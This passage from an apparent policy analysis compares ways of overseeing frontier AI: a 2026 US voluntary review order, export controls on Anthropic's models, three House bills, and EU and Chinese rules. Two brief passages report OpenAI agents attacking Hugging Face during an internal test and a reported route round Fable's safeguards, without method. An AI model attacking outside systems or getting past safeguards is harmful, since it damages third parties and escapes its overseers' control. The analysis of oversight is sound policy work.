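Permanent inspection avoids some of the problems of licensing because it covers everything a company does. The inspectors don't have to decide whether an update counts as a new product, and they can examine an agent that the company never intends to release. But after a year of working alongside the staff, they might come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating inspectors between companies would help, although developers worried about trade secrets would probably object. Inspectors also need the power to order changes, or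 at least to report directly to an authority that has it.

### The American review of 2026

In 2026, the US government began to influence which models companies could release, and when, without a licensing law or published criteria.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary review |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department places export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models |
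| 26 June | At the government's request, OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to only a small group |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release |
| 1 August | Agencies reach their deadline for completing the review framework |
| 13 October | The framework is still unpublished |

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump walked away from in May, gave the government 90 days with each model. The signed order reduced this to a maximum of 30 days.

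The National Security Agency (NSA) would set a threshold on a classified test of hacking ability. Developers of models above the threshold could give agencies early access, and the agencies would help choose the "trusted partners" who received the model next. These partners might include operators of power grids or hospitals, who could use it to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had access to the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order did not define which models it covered and provided no new money.

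The administration says all of this is voluntary. The order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include large AI developers, welcomed what its chief executive called a voluntary and phased approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. An article in Just Security argues that the president had no legal power to go further without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory system.

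But the administration had other legal powers. Ten days after signing the order, it used export controls to stop foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable and Mythos. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthropic found the rule so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone.

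Anthropic said it had tested the models with government officials, who had assured it that the models were safe. According to the Cato Institute, another private organisation had reported a way round Fable's safeguards, and the government gave only verbal evidence for the controls. Fable returned some weeks later, after private talks, with tighter safeguards, and it switched to weaker models more often. The Cato Institute concludes that nobody outside the talks knows what made the models too dangerous or, later, safe enough again.

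OpenAI was more cooperative. It showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and, at their request, began with a limited preview for partners whose names it shared with the government. The administration cleared the broad release 12 days later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for caution, and its compliance alone does not show whether those reasons or pressure from the government mattered more.

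Both actions came before the agencies' deadline for their framework. The government was therefore restricting models before it had finished the criteria it had ordered, so Anthropic could not have met them.

The Trump administration finished the framework but did not make it public. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss it with companies on 4 August, but the official it cited gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, adds that the White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it.

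An official later explained part of the reasoning to Axios, whose report tportal relays in Croatian in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Only developers and researchers who needed the criteria and test methods would receive them, and the government did not intend to publish everything that was unclassified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said that many more companies were now involved. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026), who also wrote the critical article for the Center for American Progress, said it was still unclear on 13 October which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

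It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, but hightechir's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that when the rules on which models must be tested are also secret, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on compute or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This would help developers plan without giving attackers much useful information.

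Another article in Just Security criticises the order as too weak, because a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, so it gives the government no new way to review the leading Chinese ones.

The events of June show that an American government can stop a model quickly when its developer complies, but not that it can choose the right model to stop. On 11 July, three days after GPT-5.6 was reportedly cleared, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face during an internal test that a pre-release review would not have covered.

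### The bills in Congress

Several members of Congress have introduced bills that would replace informal pressure with legal duties. The table compares the main House bills as introduced.

| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models or developers | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger ones | "Covered foundation models", to be defined in regulations | Systems offered to others that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year |
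| What triggers action | Regular duties; for emergency orders, an imminent catastrophic risk | A first release or a substantial modification | A serious incident outside structured testing |
| Who decides | Private auditors check; the commerce secretary can issue emergency orders | The NSA reviews and recommends changes | The Homeland Security Department, after consulting other agencies |
| Deadline | Incident reports within 72 hours | 30 days for the review, plus a possible 30 more | Incident reports within 15 days |
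| If the reviewer is late | The model stays in use, because release needs no prior approval | The developer may release the model | The model stays in use |
| Introduced | 23 July | 10 November | 23 July |

The American AI Security Act is the closest to licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the NSA would check models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the bill with the Republican Mike Lawler, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

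The rule on late reviews could matter more than any other clause. Suppose the NSA had two review teams and each review took the full 60 days. The teams could finish about 12 reviews a year, so if developers submitted 24 models, half could go on sale without a completed review. Congress could then weaken the law by underfunding the agency. If models instead had to wait until their reviews were finished, officials could block a company by doing nothing. It might be better to allow a limited release with monitoring when a review is late, though this would not work for open-weight models.

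Drug regulation had the same difficulty. Salvador notes that the 1938 drug law gave officials only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. In the early 1960s, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries, off the American market by repeatedly asking its maker for more evidence. Each request restarted the 60 days. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962. An AI law could give reviewers the same power explicitly, by starting the review period only once the developer had supplied everything they needed.

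The FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure, audits and emergency orders. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model documentation, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements. Developers could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, and the GAO would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the industry.

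*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no actual harm. Officials would therefore learn about many dangerous events early, but they could issue emergency orders only when a catastrophe was imminent. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines AI development spending to include security and evaluation as well as training. If a developer's size were measured by this spending, a developer that spent more on safety could face heavier duties sooner.

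The Kill Switch Act would give the government the clearest power to stop a system. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a structured test of an unreleased model, so the bill may not cover it, even though Congress had learned of the attack two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

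As described in their sponsors' summaries and press reports, none of these three bills puts a number on acceptable risk. They leave that judgment to auditors, the NSA or a department. The emergency powers also need a check. The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review restrictions, and the Cato Institute wants the government to give public reasons for them and allow appeals. Congress could, for example, make each emergency order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The judge could examine classified evidence in private, with independent experts to explain it. Under such a rule, the government would have had to show a court its evidence against Anthropic's models within two weeks.

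No bill had become law by early December. The American AI Security Act was before the House energy and intelligence committees, and the Kill Switch Act before the homeland security committee. Lieu wanted his bill passed before this Congress ends in January, when unfinished bills expire.

Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, published an outline of a new version on 19 November but had not yet published the text. The original would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors, and that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes.

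Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, overriding a Trump veto would also take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support for frontier safety rules in both parties but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

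### European enforcement and Chinese filing

The European Union's approach is closer to supervision with a power to intervene. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can examine a model, require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers.

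A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the model can stay on the market during a slow investigation. But companies know their main duties beforehand and can challenge fines in court. The American controls of June worked faster, but Anthropic had no published standard to consult. The AI Act does not fully solve that problem, because it lets companies define much of what counts as acceptable risk.

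China requires more before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file details with the authorities if they offer the public generative AI services that can influence public opinion. In practice, this works much like a licence. The rules don't apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover accidents during internal testing.

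Chinese officials have also written precise criteria. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The last rule is unusual because it limits excessive caution.

This standard shows that a government can set numerical criteria before a model exists and apply them to many products. But the criteria mostly concern what a model writes, including political content that the state forbids, and a model can pass while answering about one in twenty forbidden questions. That failure rate might be acceptable for offensive remarks but not for instructions to make a biological weapon. The Chinese rules also show that a government can use a working approval system for censorship as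 easily as for safety.

### Comparing the mistakes

Suppose an authority reviews 100 models, two of which are dangerous. It catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. On average, it will correctly refuse 1.6 models, wrongly refuse 4.9 and approve 0.4 dangerous ones. About three quarters of its refusals will therefore be mistakes, even though the review is fairly accurate.

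Suppose too that each wrong refusal costs society $5 billion in lost benefits, and that waiting for a decision costs $500 million per model. Wrong refusals then cost $24.5 billion and waiting costs $50 billion, for a total of $74.5 billion. Review is worthwhile if a dangerous model would cause more than about $47 billion in damage (74.5 ÷ 1.6). That is far above the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic event in California's law, but below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If only one model in 500 were dangerous, the damage would have to exceed about $470 billion.

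In this invented example, waiting accounts for two thirds of the total cost because every model has to wait and only a few are refused. An authority could therefore save more by clearing low-risk updates quickly than by avoiding a few wrong refusals. It could also ask for more evidence when a mistake would be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, whereas Anthropic was able to restore Fable within weeks.

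Officials may worry more about approving a dangerous model than about refusing a useful one, because everyone will know who approved a model that causes a disaster, while the people a refused model would have helped may never find out. A licensing authority is therefore likely to become too cautious over time. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer is likely to become too lenient instead. Congress could counter the authority's excessive caution by making it publish its delays and later check whether the models it refused were dangerous.

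The risk of political abuse is harder to estimate. The Center for American Progress suggests that an administration could give one party early access to a powerful model before an election, or approve a model from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a rival's. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But when the government imposed the export controls, it was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk. Even if the controls were justified, outsiders had no published standard to check them against.

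Published criteria and written reasons would make unequal treatment easier to spot. Officials with fixed terms would be harder to pressure than the director of the American testing unit, whom the White House removed in April. The administration restricted Anthropic's models without a licensing authority, so declining to create one would not remove the danger.
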